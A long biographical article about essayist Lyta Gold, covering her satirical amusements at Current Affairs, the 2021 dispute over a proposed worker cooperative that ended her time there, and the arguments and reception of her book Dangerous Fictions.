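# Lyta Gold: Current Affairs editor, essayist and author of Dangerous Fictions

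## Editor and satirist at Current Affairs

Lyta Gold is an American essayist and fiction writer. She was managing editor and amusements editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs until August 2021, when a dispute inside the magazine ended her time there. In October 2024 Soft Skull Press published her first book, *Dangerous Fictions*, about the fear of what fiction does to people.

Nathan J. Robinson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, founded Current Affairs in 2015 with Oren Nimni. It comes out every two months from New Orleans, in print and online, and covers politics and culture from the left. Subscriptions and donations pay for it, and it carries no outside advertising. A late 2020 version of Wikipedia's *Current Affairs (magazine)* lists six editors on the masthead, including Robinson as editor-in-chief, the immigration lawyer Brianna Rennix as senior editor and Gold as "amusements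 & managing editor."

The magazine mixes long arguments with nonsense, often on facing pages. Current Affairs (2020) opened its January/February issue with spoof notices. The editors announce that they came round to Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, roughly twenty seconds after receiving a large check from his foundation, and are outraged that anyone should see a connection. They also praise carnivorous plants and advertise for a professional rock chooser. A few pages later, Robinson begins a long, serious polemic against Amazon. He calls the company a dictatorship inside a democracy and describes software that fires warehouse workers who miss their quotas and cities that offer the company tax exemptions in the hope of winning its second headquarters. The same issue has articles on open borders, laziness, intellectual property and Cuban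 revolutionary posters.

It is unclear when Gold joined Current Affairs, and her author page, Current Affairs' *Articles by Lyta Gold*, gives no starting date. Her essay "World Without Men" was on the magazine's site by September 2019, and that November a sales notice, Current Affairs' *The Best Holiday Gift Imaginable* (2019), gave her title as "Managing & Amusements Editor." Some of her articles shorten this to "Managing Editor" or "Editor."

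A magazine's managing editor usually keeps an issue on schedule and sees the copy through editing, layout and printing. Gold's other title, amusements editor, is less common. Amusements are the satirical games, quizzes, lists and comics that Current Affairs prints among its articles, and Gold invented many of the ones she edited. The notes to Obsolete's episode *13*, a long interview with her for the podcast *The Most Interesting People I Know*, describe them as "often the brainchild of Lyta." Her author page also includes several essays, short satirical fiction about a senator who meets alien invaders, and an interview with Jamaal Bowman, who was then a candidate for Congress in New York.

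### How an amusement works

A Current Affairs amusement usually borrows a format that readers know from childhood or from wasting time, and fills it with a political complaint. One example is *Quest for Healthcare*, which appeared under Gold's byline in October 2020. It is a map for an imaginary role-playing game called "Advanced Plans & Premiums," a play on Advanced Dungeons & Dragons. Aidan Y-M drew the illustrations and contributed some of the jokes. In the game, an evil warlock named Pharma the Big has rotted healing magic. One member of the player's party has caught a plague, and the others must cross the Kingdom of Wellnessia to find a cure.

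Each place on the map stands for something an American patient would recognize. The Primary Care Forest costs 40 gold to enter, and visitors may stay only fifteen minutes. Nobody can get a diagnosis in the Mysterious Illness Mire. Visitors can cross the Specialist Desert only on the Referral Riverboat, which sails once a month. One region is labeled "On Hold," and its only instruction is "Good luck."

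Healing is normally easy in a fantasy game, where a spell or potion gets a wounded fighter back up. Gold makes it the whole quest, so the player needs heroism and faces danger for what should be a routine errand. The rules also trap the party. The Emergency Tavern heals the sick companion, but the innkeepers hold the patient as collateral until the party completes the Medical Billing Dungeon. A Prescription Drug Troll guards the entrance, and no one who went in has ever come out. The treatment succeeds but the party still loses, which is a fair description of medical debt. The party can't beat the warlock, the only way to restore free healing, until "the next module."

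The map is a slightly muddled diagnosis of American healthcare. Its villain is the drug industry, but most of the misery it shows (referrals, billing, hold music, unavoidable ambulance rides) comes from insurers and hospitals. Gold also doesn't propose a remedy. The format works well for showing the obstacles side by side, because they look deliberate when seen together, whereas patients usually meet them one at a time as separate pieces of bad luck.

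*Build Your Own All-Purpose Bidenism*, a fill-in-the-blanks generator, came out in Current Affairs in July 2020, when Joe Biden was about to become the Democratic nominee for president. It casts the reader as Biden, asleep in a basement in Wilmington when an aide rushes in because the press needs a comment on an unspecified event. The reader's initials select two nouns, their star sign selects the verb, the last digit of their birth year selects an adjective, and their level of depression, on a scale of 1 to 20, selects a garbled ending. A Leo with the initials R.B. and a birth year ending in 4 tells the nation that it needs a kill list, not ice cream, and that "we gotta bomb this articulate issue."

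Much of this is an easy joke about an old man losing his train of thought, but the word lists are political. The nouns include "drones," "war" and "a kill list" alongside "milk" and "the pool," a reference to the record of the administration in which Biden was vice president. The verbs include "touch," "smell" and "sniff," an allusion to complaints about how Biden behaved around women. "Clean," "articulate" and "bright" are words that got Biden into trouble in 2007, when he used them to describe Barack Obama. Using a star sign to produce the statement also implies that the event that prompted it had no bearing on its content. A reader named Michael Hurley liked the piece enough to build a working interactive version.

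Bureaucracy was another favorite target, and the magazine combined satire of it with argument. In its May/June issue, Current Affairs (2020) printed an essay by Rennix on the immigration courts, with a flowchart by the artist Jon White in the middle. Rennix describes families who reported a new address to immigration officers, weren't told that the court needed a separate form, and then received deportation orders for missing hearings they didn't know about. She also describes clerks rejecting emergency filings because the pages lacked punched holes, in one case with a hole punch right next to the clerk. That November, the magazine published a game, *Can You Beat the Bureaucracy?* (Current Affairs, 2020), online under Gold's byline. Its premise is that only technicalities matter in the land of bureaucracy, not the truth, and that the player has already made a mistake before starting. Someone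 who saw only the game would get its exasperation but not the cases in Rennix's essay that support it.

### The Big Book and the podcasts

By the end of 2019, Current Affairs had enough amusements for a book. Gold co-edited the *Current Affairs Big Book of Amusements*, a full-color parody of a children's activity book that combined favorites from the magazine with new material. The magazine's shop lists it at $30 and describes it as an activity book "for left-wing adults," with more than 100 games and comics. In its November announcement, the magazine suggested that Lenin might have made something like it if he had edited *Highlights for Children* and developed a sense of humor.

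It contains complete board games, among them Socialist Monopoly, a race to pay off student debt, and a version of Clue in which players match each dead billionaire to the reason the billionaire deserved it. It also has paper dolls of Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British Labour Party, a panorama of Hell and the people who deserve to be there, and a list of pranks to play on immigration agents. Some pages are simply silly, such as one where a squid practices law. Others use the schoolbook format to teach something. The most obvious example is an exercise in which readers match crimes committed by the United States to the countries where they took place. Readers need to know some history to finish it, and those who can't finish it discover an uncomfortable gap in their knowledge.

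The book also had a practical purpose, since its sales helped to pay for a magazine without advertisers.

Current Affairs started a podcast in 2018, and Gold was one of its voices. She also gave a nearly two-hour interview on *The Most Interesting People I Know*, whose host called the Current Affairs show both his biggest competitor and his main source of guests. The interview is the longest conversation about her interests from these years. Obsolete's list of the subjects includes feminism and feminist utopias, changing norms of consent, "cancel culture," the limits of identity politics, and comedy, including whether any topic should be off limits.

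Most of those subjects also appear in her satire. One of her quizzes asks "Is My Feminism Angry Enough?", and another satirizes evolutionary psychology. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist known for arguing from statistics that violence has declined and life has improved, came up in the interview and was a regular target of the amusements. The Big Book has a comic about him, and Gold's "Welcome to Pinkertown" is set in a place "Where the data show that everything is A-okay!" Her most substantial essay on fiction begins with the same complacency she mocks there, the belief that history has settled into steady improvement.

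### "When History Happens"

Gold's serious writing for the magazine was often about popular culture. Wikipedia's editors cite "World Without Men" as an example of the magazine's criticism in that field. *When History Happens* (Gold, 2020), the essay closest to the concerns of her later book, appeared in December 2020, at the end of the first year of Covid. In it, she discusses a common remark at the time, that people suddenly felt they were living through history. She finds the remark odd because people are always living in history, and a period feels "historic" only when dramatic events affect them directly. She then asks why anyone had believed otherwise. In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union fell, Americans heard that history was over and that slow progress would follow forever. That story obviously served liberal capitalism, but Gold thinks it was also a comfort, because it is frightening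 that nobody inside history knows how it will turn out.

Gold explores that fear through the work of Connie Willis, an American science-fiction novelist who has won eleven Hugo awards but, Gold complains, has very little fame outside the genre. Willis's time-travel stories follow historians from Oxford in the 2050s who visit the past to observe it. They believe that physics prevents them from changing anything, and they are under orders not to try. In *Blackout* and *All Clear* (2010), a single novel in two volumes, three of them are stranded in London during the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940 and 1941. They keep helping people, and one accidentally saves lives at Dunkirk. As things go wrong, they begin to suspect that they were mistaken about the physics and that their kindness may have lost the Allies the war. By then they know no more about the future than the Londoners around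 them.

Gold thinks historical fiction is best at giving readers a sense of what events might have felt like to people who didn't know how they would end. Her other main example is *Doomsday Book*, in which a pompous professor maintains that people in the 1300s were so used to death that they felt no grief. A student named Kivrin then lands in the middle of the Black Death, nurses a village where everyone dies, and finds the villagers "frightened and brave and irreplaceable." Willis can make the professor's claim hard to keep believing while one reads, though a novel can't refute it as archival evidence could. Gold says openly that she values the books for that emotional force, but she doesn't say that it makes anyone behave better afterward.

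She is more definite about patriotic stories. The historian Richard Overy calls the "Blitz spirit" a cruel myth, cheerful propaganda that covered up untreated trauma, and Gold accepts much of this. She adds that Churchill's government neglected to build deep shelters, partly because it feared workers would grow too attached to safety to return to their factories. In 2020 she saw companies use the same plucky tone to sell bottled water and home goods. Yet she thinks the cheeriness worked in both periods because it gave people a sense of agency and company and a picture of life after the emergency. She cites a study of ten British cities in which the belief that "we are all in it together" did the most to make people follow the lockdown. By this account, a story told for cynical reasons can still help the people who hear it.

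But people can also act in solidarity without government slogans. In 1940 Londoners bought Underground tickets and then refused to leave the platforms until the raids were over. There were too many of them to remove, and the authorities had to reconsider their policy on shelters. Gold takes this episode from an article in the *Lancet* and sets it beside Willis's fictional version of the occupied station at Holborn. The episode is the best evidence in the essay, because ordinary people acting together changed what a government did.

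Gold then turns to the left, her own side. She writes that it is right to look for structural causes but can easily get lost in "the systemic" and forget that systems consist of individuals' choices, which gain power when people make them collectively. Despair then becomes an excuse, because people who are certain they are powerless have no need to try. She also rejects the claim, which she saw circulating on the left, that the two sides in the Second World War were more or less equally bad. The outcome mattered enormously to the people the Nazis meant to kill. She agrees with one of Willis's historians, who concludes that no single thing won the war and that it took a million people, including air-raid wardens, vicars and mathematicians.

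*All Clear* ends with the timeline intact, apparently in part because of the historians' good deeds. Gold calls this "true, or at least close to true" of the real world, and says that collective acts of bravery and mutual aid are the only thing that has ever worked. That claim is too strong for her own examples. Willis could make kindness add up in her novel. Gold also cites the New Deal and the wartime economy as proof that mobilization against climate change is possible, but governments planned, financed and enforced those programs. The people on the Underground platforms won by making the state act. Gold's more careful claim is that people living through events get no proof that their efforts count, but have to do the work anyway.

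## The 2021 dispute and departure from Current Affairs

Gold left Current Affairs after its editor-in-chief, Nathan Robinson, asked her and two colleagues on August 8, 2021, to resign. Ten days later, she and four others published an open letter saying that he had fired them for trying to start a worker cooperative, a business that its workers own and govern, usually with one vote each. Robinson apologized for his actions but denied firing anyone or acting to stop a cooperative.

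The story spread quickly, often as a joke about socialism. Some reporting was more careful. Gawker interviewed Robinson, Gold and two other staff members for *The Implosion at Current Affairs*. The longest account is Yasmin Nair's *What Really Happened at Current Affairs?* (2023), which contests the letter and the coverage that repeated it. Nair is the magazine's unpaid editor-at-large, a longtime contributor and a friend of Robinson's. Her account is valuable because it quotes internal emails and describes recordings of meetings that the news reports don't cover, but outsiders can't check much of it.

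### Who ran the magazine

Current Affairs' *About Us* page (May 2021) said the magazine was "working on becoming a truly democratic workplace." All full-time staff, including Robinson, already earned the same salary of $45,000 a year. It was less clear who had the power to make decisions. A board of directors formally governed the company, which had no shareholders. According to Nair, the directors in 2021 were Robinson, his co-founder Oren Nimni, three other lawyers who wrote for the magazine, and Gold.

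Gold was therefore a director as well as an employee, and Nair criticizes the press for leaving this out. Her board seat may not have given Gold much authority. Nair herself says that the board met irregularly and never took minutes, and its president, Adrian Rennix, called it "a mostly ceremonial body."

In The Uprising's *Inside The Chaos At ‘Current Affairs’*, a newsletter report published on the day of the open letter, Gold said that Robinson wanted a say in small decisions but often wasn't around to make them, so she kept lists of writers' questions that she had no authority to answer. Allegra Silcox, the business manager, set up a Slack bot to remind him. Gold guessed that he answered 70 percent of the time or less. She called these troubles a "minor impetus" for reorganizing and said the major one was the wish for a more democratic organization.

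Silcox had started in March 2020. The signatories wrote that the magazine hired her with instructions to help make the workplace more democratic. Nair objects that the job advertisement covered circulation, sales and promotion and didn't mention restructuring. But Rennix, who sat in on the final interviews, said that Silcox had that mandate. Both could be right, since employers often use interviews to discuss duties that they left out of the advertisement.

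Silcox interviewed everyone on the staff and sent out a survey with questions about hiring, firing and whether the magazine should have bosses. She told Gawker that the staff generally seemed to favor a cooperative. Nair, who has seen the survey responses, says that respondents did not make one a priority. People praised a "radically egalitarian" workplace but complained that nobody knew who made which decisions. An anonymous editor told The Uprising that a nonprofit and a cooperative had both come up, but that no one had worked out the specifics of either. Nair denies that anyone was organizing to start a cooperative but lists it among the options under discussion.

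### What a cooperative would have changed

Members of a worker cooperative usually share both profits and control. Silcox said the staff weren't interested in the profits, because the magazine didn't try to make any. They wanted bylaws, agreed ways of making decisions, and an equal vote for everyone on who could become a member.

That would have been a large change for Robinson. He had chosen the existing directors himself, picking the people he most trusted to look after the magazine and, if necessary, to fire him. In a cooperative he would have answered to the people he supervised, with one vote among a very small staff. Nair says that Silcox also wanted to abolish the board and give its powers to the staff. Robinson could still have been in charge of the articles, since members of a cooperative can elect or appoint an editor and not interfere with the editing, but he would have kept that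 job only as long as they consented.

Robinson preferred a nonprofit under a board. The staff told Gawker that they had rejected this more than a year earlier for tax reasons. On its own page, the magazine gave a political reason for avoiding 501(c)(3) status, the usual status for charities, because 501(c)(3) organizations can't endorse candidates.

### August 7 and 8

The argument began a few days before the online staff retreat. Silcox told Gawker that when she went over the proposal with Robinson and the other full-time staff, he became upset, argued for a nonprofit and walked out before they had agreed on anything. Nair, giving Robinson's side, says that Silcox and the administrative assistant, Kate Christian Gauthreaux, pressed him to accept changes before the retreat and warned that people might quit if he refused. He also disagreed with them about hiring a new online editor, Lily Sánchez,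 whom he had supported.

On August 6 Robinson wrote to four of the directors, but not to Gold. In the email, which Nair quotes at length, he asked them not to surrender their authority and said he had no confidence in the full-time staff to govern the magazine. Three replied in agreement, according to Nair. One, Vanessa Bee, wrote that the board shouldn't "rubber-stamp" Silcox's plan without a full discussion.

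Everyone met on Zoom the next day. The signatories wrote that Robinson "became agitated" and accused them of disregarding the vision for the magazine that he had published in its first issue. Gauthreaux said Robinson described the earlier conversation as something close to a coup. Nair, working from the recording, writes that Robinson asked Silcox directly whether abolishing the board was still possible. Silcox avoided the question at first, then said it was. None of these accounts describes a staff vote to adopt a cooperative, although Vice's *What Happened at Current Affairs* (2021) mentions a plan to hold a vote at the retreat.

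On August 8, Robinson canceled two planning meetings and began removing people from Slack. Gauthreaux phoned him to ask whether they still had a job and, by their account, he answered, "No, I'm afraid not." He then emailed Gold, Silcox and Gauthreaux to ask for their resignations. He told Aisling McCrea, a freelancer who produced the podcast, that she would no longer run it but could be a contributing editor, and he asked Rennix to step down from the board. Gold told Vice that she tried to reason with Robinson, and that when she said he was destroying Current Affairs, he replied that he was saving it.

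He criticized people's work in the emails, but apologized for them within a day. Nair says he told Gold that she seemed to hate managing writers and their work, but Gold's public comments suggest she was frustrated because she couldn't manage them properly. In a tweet that Co-op News reprinted in *Clash of values at left-wing journal*, she said she had loved the job, the articles she edited and the people she worked with.

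### "Effectively fired"

The open letter came out on August 18. Its signatories included Gold, Silcox, Gauthreaux, McCrea and Cate Root, a former administrator whose title was "Poet at Large." Nair points out that Root wasn't an employee that August, though she was due to return in September as a part-time freelance editor.

They wrote that Robinson had "unilaterally fired most of the workforce" to avoid a restructuring that would limit his power. Gold posted the letter on Twitter and wrote that he had "effectively fired" her and most of the staff for trying to organize a cooperative. Gold, who had written spoof announcements for the magazine for years, added, "This isn't a bit. I wish it was," according to Newsweek.

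The word "effectively" matters because, as the signatories acknowledged in a footnote, Robinson had technically requested resignations. In the same footnote, according to Fox Business' *Socialist magazine Current Affairs staff 'effectively fired'*, they said that he had told staff he would replace them and had told Gold she was fired. Under a policy the magazine had already adopted, he couldn't dismiss anyone without a two-week performance plan, except for harassment or gross misconduct. In a statement quoted by Co-op News, Robinson said, "Nobody has been fired." The three staff members refused to resign and stayed on the payroll.

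Nair thinks this matters. The magazine's rule against arbitrary dismissal held, and she thinks a left that fought for such protections should notice when one works. That is a good point about the staff's legal position, but it poorly describes August 8, when people lost access to their workplace and the boss told one of them that their job was gone. Rennix called the episode "attempted firings." Rennix had represented the departing staff in the severance talks and so wasn't neutral, but the phrase fits the facts that both sides accept.

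Gold's case differed slightly from the others' because Robinson soon wanted her back in some form. He said he felt stupid about asking her to resign and "begged her not to go." According to Nair, he wanted her to be a contributing editor and full-time staff writer, since he still thought she was wrong for managing editor. In an email to Gold that Vice quoted, he admitted that he wanted a managing editor "who I am clearly supervising." Gold described the same request less kindly in a tweet included in Now My News' *Dear comrades... you're fired!* (2021), a repost of a newspaper story. She wrote that she had thought he valued her as a partner, and "turns out he thought I should be his servant."

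### Robinson's reasons

The strongest evidence for the letter came from an email Robinson wrote to Gold, which Motherboard, Vice's technology site, obtained. In it he said that he thought of the magazine as "mine in my guts" and that he had looked as if he cared about democracy when "I actually want to control everything," which he called shameful to admit. The signatories quoted another admission, that he thought he should be "on top of the org chart," with everyone else chosen by him and reporting to him. Vice dated the email to August 8, but Robinson probably wrote it on August 9, since he refers in it to what Gold "saw yesterday."

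Nair complains that Gold quoted selectively from Robinson's apology and that few reporters read all of it. Robinson was certainly distraught, and people in that state sometimes confess to more than they did. But he gave much the same explanation on Facebook on August 18, after nine days to think about it, writing that sharing power over something he had put his "heart and soul into" had felt very difficult, and that this was a personal weakness at odds with his principles.

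The Facebook statement, which Now My News reprinted in full, also contains his best defense. He wrote that nobody at the magazine was accountable for getting work done, and that a cooperative was one proposed solution. He thought more horizontal decision-making would make this problem worse and make it harder for him to produce the magazine he wanted. He had resisted staff ownership because he didn't think anyone, including himself, should own Current Affairs. He was also worried about money because subscriptions weren't doing well, and he told Gawker that web traffic was falling.

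His later statements put less weight on the restructuring. He told Newsweek that he asked for the resignations because he believed the magazine's future was at risk, and that the disagreement was over whom to hire as an editor. He told The Uprising that there had been no union drive and that he would have supported one, but this doesn't answer the open letter, which was about a cooperative. In Current Affairs' *Announcement* (October 2021), he cited dissatisfaction with the magazine's performance, people who were wrong for their roles, and a dispute between the business and editorial staff over editorial control. That last explanation doesn't fit Gold well, since she was the other senior editor.

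Nair argues that Current Affairs suffered from what the feminist writer Jo Freeman called "the tyranny of structurelessness," in which a group that avoids formal hierarchy ends up with an informal one that nobody can hold to account. In her view, the directors neglected their duties, too many people treated the magazine as a club for writers, and everyone then let Robinson take all the blame. Much of this is persuasive, and Gold and Silcox made some of the same complaints about unclear roles. Nair is less convincing when she says that the story about a cooperative was false. In an August 6 email that she quotes, Robinson asked the board to keep power out of the staff's hands, two days before he asked three staff members to leave. The email shows that he was worried about who would govern the magazine, though it doesn't prove that the proposal was his only reason, or even that he would have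 rejected every kind of cooperative.

Nair's account includes no answers from Gold. Nair writes that she asked every signatory for an interview, but adds in a footnote that she did not ask Gold, who had told her never to get in touch again.

### The settlement and afterward

The board put the magazine on hiatus, agreed to pay the staff through September, and asked them what they wanted. On August 11, according to Nair, Gold replied for the group that they didn't want to come back. They thought a year's severance would be fairest but knew it might be impossible. Two days later Robinson proposed a total of $234,352 over a year and offered to take on as a personal debt whatever the magazine couldn't pay. The board didn't accept the proposal.

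Nair argues from these emails that the staff misled the public on August 18, when Gold asked for donations and tweeted that they "may or may not be able to return." Her suggestion that they might return is hard to reconcile with the August 11 email. But the money was less certain than Nair suggests. Robinson told Gawker on August 18 that he was still working on a severance agreement and that it might have to be two months' pay, depending on how many subscribers left. Silcox said that until the night before, the staff hadn't known whether they could pay their September rent.

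In the end the board paid the departing staff their salaries and benefits through December, and they resigned. Current Affairs put the total at more than $74,000 for three employees and three part-time contractors. Nair's figure is $76,014 for seven people, about a third of what the magazine had in the bank. For someone on Gold's salary, nearly five months' pay would be roughly $18,000. Gold called the severance "small," which annoyed Nair, but a sum that was large for the magazine could easily be small for someone who had lost her job. Nobody had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

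Current Affairs resumed publication in October 2021 after skipping an issue. Robinson stayed as editor-in-chief, and Sánchez later became managing editor. Robinson promised to consult labor organizers and encourage the staff to consider a union. He also promised to convert the magazine to a 501(c)(3), which it had said on its own page it didn't want to be, but he didn't promise to make it a cooperative.

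Gold went on to freelance. For many months her name on Twitter was "lyta gold, fired for doing socialism." In January 2022, when the magazine's Instagram account posted art from an amusement she had written, she remarked that her intellectual property rights as a former employee were "ill-defined." The post came down after her followers complained. Nair replies that the work belonged to the magazine.

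Gold had told The Uprising that she lost a job and a friend at once. She was still thinking about the friendship in November 2022, when she wrote a Patreon essay on *The Banshees of Inisherin*, a film about a man who abruptly drops his closest friend. She wrote that at Current Affairs she thought she had found a way to work with people that didn't depend on "a notion of service," where they could "jam together" like musicians in a pub. She couldn't decide whether that had been naive. Nair takes the passage as proof that Gold never understood she was at work. But Robinson had described the magazine in similar terms in August 2021, when he told the staff that he had let it become an "egalitarian community of friends" while privately believing that it was his.

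## Dangerous Fictions: the argument and its reception

Gold's first book began as an idea for an article. In 2021, the year she left Current Affairs, campaigns to ban books grew in the United States, and she considered writing about why people think books are dangerous. She recalled in Publishers Weekly's *How Dangerous Fictions by Lyta Gold Got Made* (2024) that the new fear resembled other popular ideas about the power of art that had been driving her crazy for a decade, and that she realized she had too much material for an article.

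Soft Skull Press reviewed Gold's proposal in 2022 and published *Dangerous Fictions: The Fear of Fantasy and the Invention of Reality* in hardcover on October 29, 2024. The paperback followed on October 14, 2025, according to a listing by Turnaround, a British distributor. The book has 352 pages, and Soft Skull's page for it lists an honorable mention in the Pop Culture Association awards. Farjana Yasmin drew a pile of burning books for the cover, in a cartoonish style that she thought suited Gold's humor. Chapter titles such as "Get a load of these crazy broads" and "Stop making fun of our Übermenschen!!!", listed in the Arlington Heights Memorial Library catalog, would have fit in at Current Affairs.

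On July 1, 2024, four months before the book came out, The New York Times ran an essay by Gold, "Book Bans Are on the Rise. But Fear of Fiction Is Nothing New." The blog post *Fiction and democracy* reproduces the essay's main paragraph, which matches a passage in the book almost word for word.

### Other people's reading

People who are anxious about fiction usually fear what Gold calls "mimetic responses," in which readers or viewers imitate what a story shows them. In a line that Kirkus Reviews quotes, she adds that they fear this "not so much from ourselves but from other people."

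Gwen Papp, who reviewed the book for *The Rumpus* (2024), recognized the habit. When her twin daughters were about seven, the parents she knew started asking whether graphic novels were a good idea and whether it was a problem that some girls only wanted to read *Rainbow Fairies*. Papp had grown up on *Flowers in the Attic* and assumed her girls would be fine. After reading Gold, she decided the parents had really been worrying about who their children would become and whether they could control it.

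Gold traces the fear of fiction to the fact that nobody can see into anyone else's mind. Fiction seems to offer a view inside, and it is often more compelling than real life, so people fear it might win others over to ideas they hate. In a democracy, those others can organize and may use their power for social progress or, as she wrote in the Times, for laws that terrorize minorities. "Fiction is the story of other people," she concluded, and "this is what makes it dangerous." She thinks this is why democracies commonly have moral panics over fiction, in which the public becomes alarmed that stories threaten society's morals. Dictatorships censor novels too, but a dictator can do it without public alarm. Showing that democracies panic more would require comparing countries.

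Critics of the first novels said the books were ruining the character of the young women who enjoyed them. Later generations worried about comic books, pulp novels, Dungeons & Dragons, video games and superhero movies. The supposed victims are usually women and children, and the people who want to protect them usually have authority over them. Gold therefore argues that a panic about art is largely a disguised panic about power. Each side wants the right to shape the future. The fight over books also distracts everyone from harder questions about money and political organization.

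The long history of alarm over fiction is a good reason to distrust the latest alarm, but it doesn't prove that every alarm was false. Even if people exaggerated the danger of novels in 1800, a warning about something on television now could still be right. Gold therefore needs a separate argument about what stories do to people, and she develops much of it in answer to Plato.

### Plato's case against the poets

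In the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates design an ideal city and decide which stories its citizens may hear. Homer and Hesiod are a problem because, as Gold puts it, they portrayed the gods as "murderous, adulterous assholes." A child who hears that Zeus did something will think it acceptable to do the same, so the city has to supervise its storytellers and remove the vice and cruelty from their work.

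In Book 10, Plato returns to the subject and praises the city's "rejection of imitative poetry". Ben-Asher (2023), in *Poetic Imitation*, reads the argument as three charges. The first is that poets aren't qualified to teach anyone, because tragedy requires only skill at imitation. The other two depend on Plato's theory that the soul has three parts: reason, spirit (roughly, the source of courage and pride) and appetite. Poetry strengthens the appetites and, more seriously in Plato's view, softens the spirit.

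In Gold's reading, Plato treats a story about bad behavior as an endorsement of it and a "social license" to copy it. She replies that this follows only if readers can do nothing but identify with the hero and absorb the hero's values, and she thinks people who believe this of readers rarely believe it of themselves. She also objects to Plato's remedy of allowing only approved stories, because someone has to choose them. According to Papp, Gold argues that a link between Western authoritarianism and the wish to keep storytelling in the hands of the powerful goes back to this part of the *Republic*. When Gold asks herself whether fiction is dangerous, she answers, "Sure. But life is dangerous," and says that the alternative is stagnation.

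In *Art and Mimesis in Plato's Republic*, published in the London Review of Books, the classicist M. F. Burnyeat writes that Plato banished Homer and the great dramatists for writing the wrong sort of poetry, and wanted the right sort to be everywhere in his city. This corrects a common version of the history, in which Plato banished poetry itself. The correction helps Gold's case, since a ruler who allows poetry but chooses the poets has more use for power than one who simply dislikes verse. Burnyeat also thinks the proper answer to Plato is to defend poets' freedom to write what they wish, which is close to Gold's own conclusion.

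Gold's remark about "other people" fits Plato, the founding case in her history, less well, because he may have feared for himself as well as for others. Socrates admits in Book 10 that he has loved Homer since childhood, and he says that poetry can harm even good people, with very few exceptions. *Lit Packs a Powerful Punch* (2024), a post on the blog Better Living Through Beowulf, argues that Plato banned Homer because he loved the poems and felt his own reason slipping when he heard them.

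### Representation in young adult novels

Gold finds the same idea about endorsement in quarrels over young adult fiction. Readers, mostly on the left and some of them authors themselves, accuse a novel of depicting a minority group badly or of letting a character hold ugly views. They reason, much as Plato did about stories of Zeus, that young readers will absorb what the protagonist thinks, so a book that shows prejudice will spread it, and the author is responsible for the damage.

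Gold gives several reasons for rejecting this, in passages that readers have copied onto the Goodreads page for *Dangerous Fictions*. If readers were that impressionable, she argues, no novel for young people could safely show the world as it is. She also argues that when characters exist mainly to set an example, reading becomes a trial in which readers must always prosecute or defend them, and anyone who enjoyed the book becomes a codefendant. She concedes that the left has some excuse for reading this way. For a long time, critics forgave white male authors and their self-absorbed heroes almost automatically, and treated the opinion that a book was misogynist as if it were a criminal charge, but she calls the present mood an overcorrection.

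She also thinks that the demand falls mainly on women. People now tend to picture a writer as a woman, she argues, and still expect women to look after everyone else's feelings and "moral hygiene." Gold told Michelle Petty in BUST's *Fiction, Fear, and Fascism* that a reader upset by a book can express the hurt constructively "without tagging the writer on social media and demanding recompense." So she accepts harsh criticism and readers saying that a book hurt them, but objects when they act as if the writer owes them compensation.

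Gold's political objection is that activists who believe they must fix representation before any other progress is possible can put off addressing material inequality until white people change their views. Publishers can keep paying badly and hiring mostly white staff while people argue about a fictional character.

This is a good account of how the quarrels go wrong, but it doesn't answer every complaint about representation. A reader can object to a demeaning portrait of her own community without thinking that anyone will imitate it, since she may find it false or insulting. Gold's argument works against critics who predict harm to other people, but it is much weaker against critics who are speaking for themselves.

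### Criticism of both sides

Gold says that objections from the right and the left "arise from the same misguided presumptions" about what stories do, how they should be regulated and whether they need a justification. An unsigned review in *Publishers Weekly* credits her with avoiding "false equivalencies" between the two sides.

The two sides differ mostly in what they can do. Right-wing groups run nationally coordinated campaigns and can get a school district to take a book away from all its students. Left-wing critics are scattered and rely mostly on social media. They can make a writer's life miserable and sometimes lose her a contract, but they can't usually stop a teenager from borrowing the book.

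Gold also distinguishes their motives, but less fairly. She writes that the left's "book cancelers" are trying to address real and complicated concerns, while the right's banners "simply love power and hate time." She observes that some of the Florida parents who fear books seem indifferent to school shootings, and infers that they would rather have their children dead than changed. One Goodreads reviewer, Steph, calls lines like the one about power and time a liberal cliché that lets Gold avoid proving anything. Another, a librarian who posts as K., finds Gold's description of the banners accurate. K. adds that it is naive to tell them they may choose only for their own children, because they believe they are saving civilization, which has to include other people's children. This explanation is more useful than a love of power because it accounts for the banners' sincerity and their refusal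 to compromise. It also fits Gold's theory better. If panics about art are panics about power, the theory should apply to her allies too, since they also want some say over what young people grow up believing.

Gold criticized her allies for a practical reason. If the left accepts that fiction is dangerous and disagrees only about which books to remove, it has no principle for opposing the right, and whichever side is stronger at the time will win. She wants to reject the premise altogether.

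In the BUST interview, Gold offered a test that applies to everyone. The test is whether a person wants the world to change so that all people can be equal, happy and safe, or wants other people to have normal desires so that "I—personally—never have to feel weirded out." Gold thinks only the first is politics. Her example of the second is disapproval of romance novels about shapeshifting dragons. She said such novels may well shape their readers' reality, but that this may be none of anyone else's business.

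### What fiction can't do, and copaganda

Gold is just as skeptical of people who praise fiction for its good effects. She doubts the popular claim that novels make readers more empathetic. According to Cindy Pham, a Goodreads reader, Gold also notes that people often expect authors of color in particular to supply that empathy. Gold compares recommending great books for self-improvement to a wellness diet, and she denies that watching or promoting something the far right dislikes is a political act. Fiction lets people feel that they have done "some kind of interior political work" while nothing outside them changes.

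Climate fiction is her clearest example. A novel can make a hotter planet feel real, but Bader reports in *Dangerous Fictions by Lyta Gold* that Gold insists only human beings can dismantle the fossil fuel system and build another. She says of a hypothetical anti-capitalist novel that "it would just be a novel" and wouldn't affect capitalism. This is consistent with her 2020 essay on Connie Willis, in which she admired the novels' emotional force and credited political change to people acting together.

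But if fiction has so little power over what people do, why defend it or criticize its politics? Defending it is easier to justify. Officials who ban a book exercise power over students, librarians and writers, and wrong them whether or not the book would have had any effect. Gold also thinks fiction has value apart from its uses, for readers who enjoy it and artists who need to make it. People can object to a ban without proving that the novel improves teenagers.

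Political criticism is harder to justify, and Gold's own discussion of copaganda, a critical name for entertainment that flatters the police, shows why. Most people have never seen a murder investigation, but they may have watched several hundred on television, in which detectives are dedicated and nearly always catch the right man. Gold believes such shows affect how viewers see real police. K. thinks she comes close to calling the shows irresponsible because of how they might influence people's behavior, which is what the people she criticizes say about other stories.

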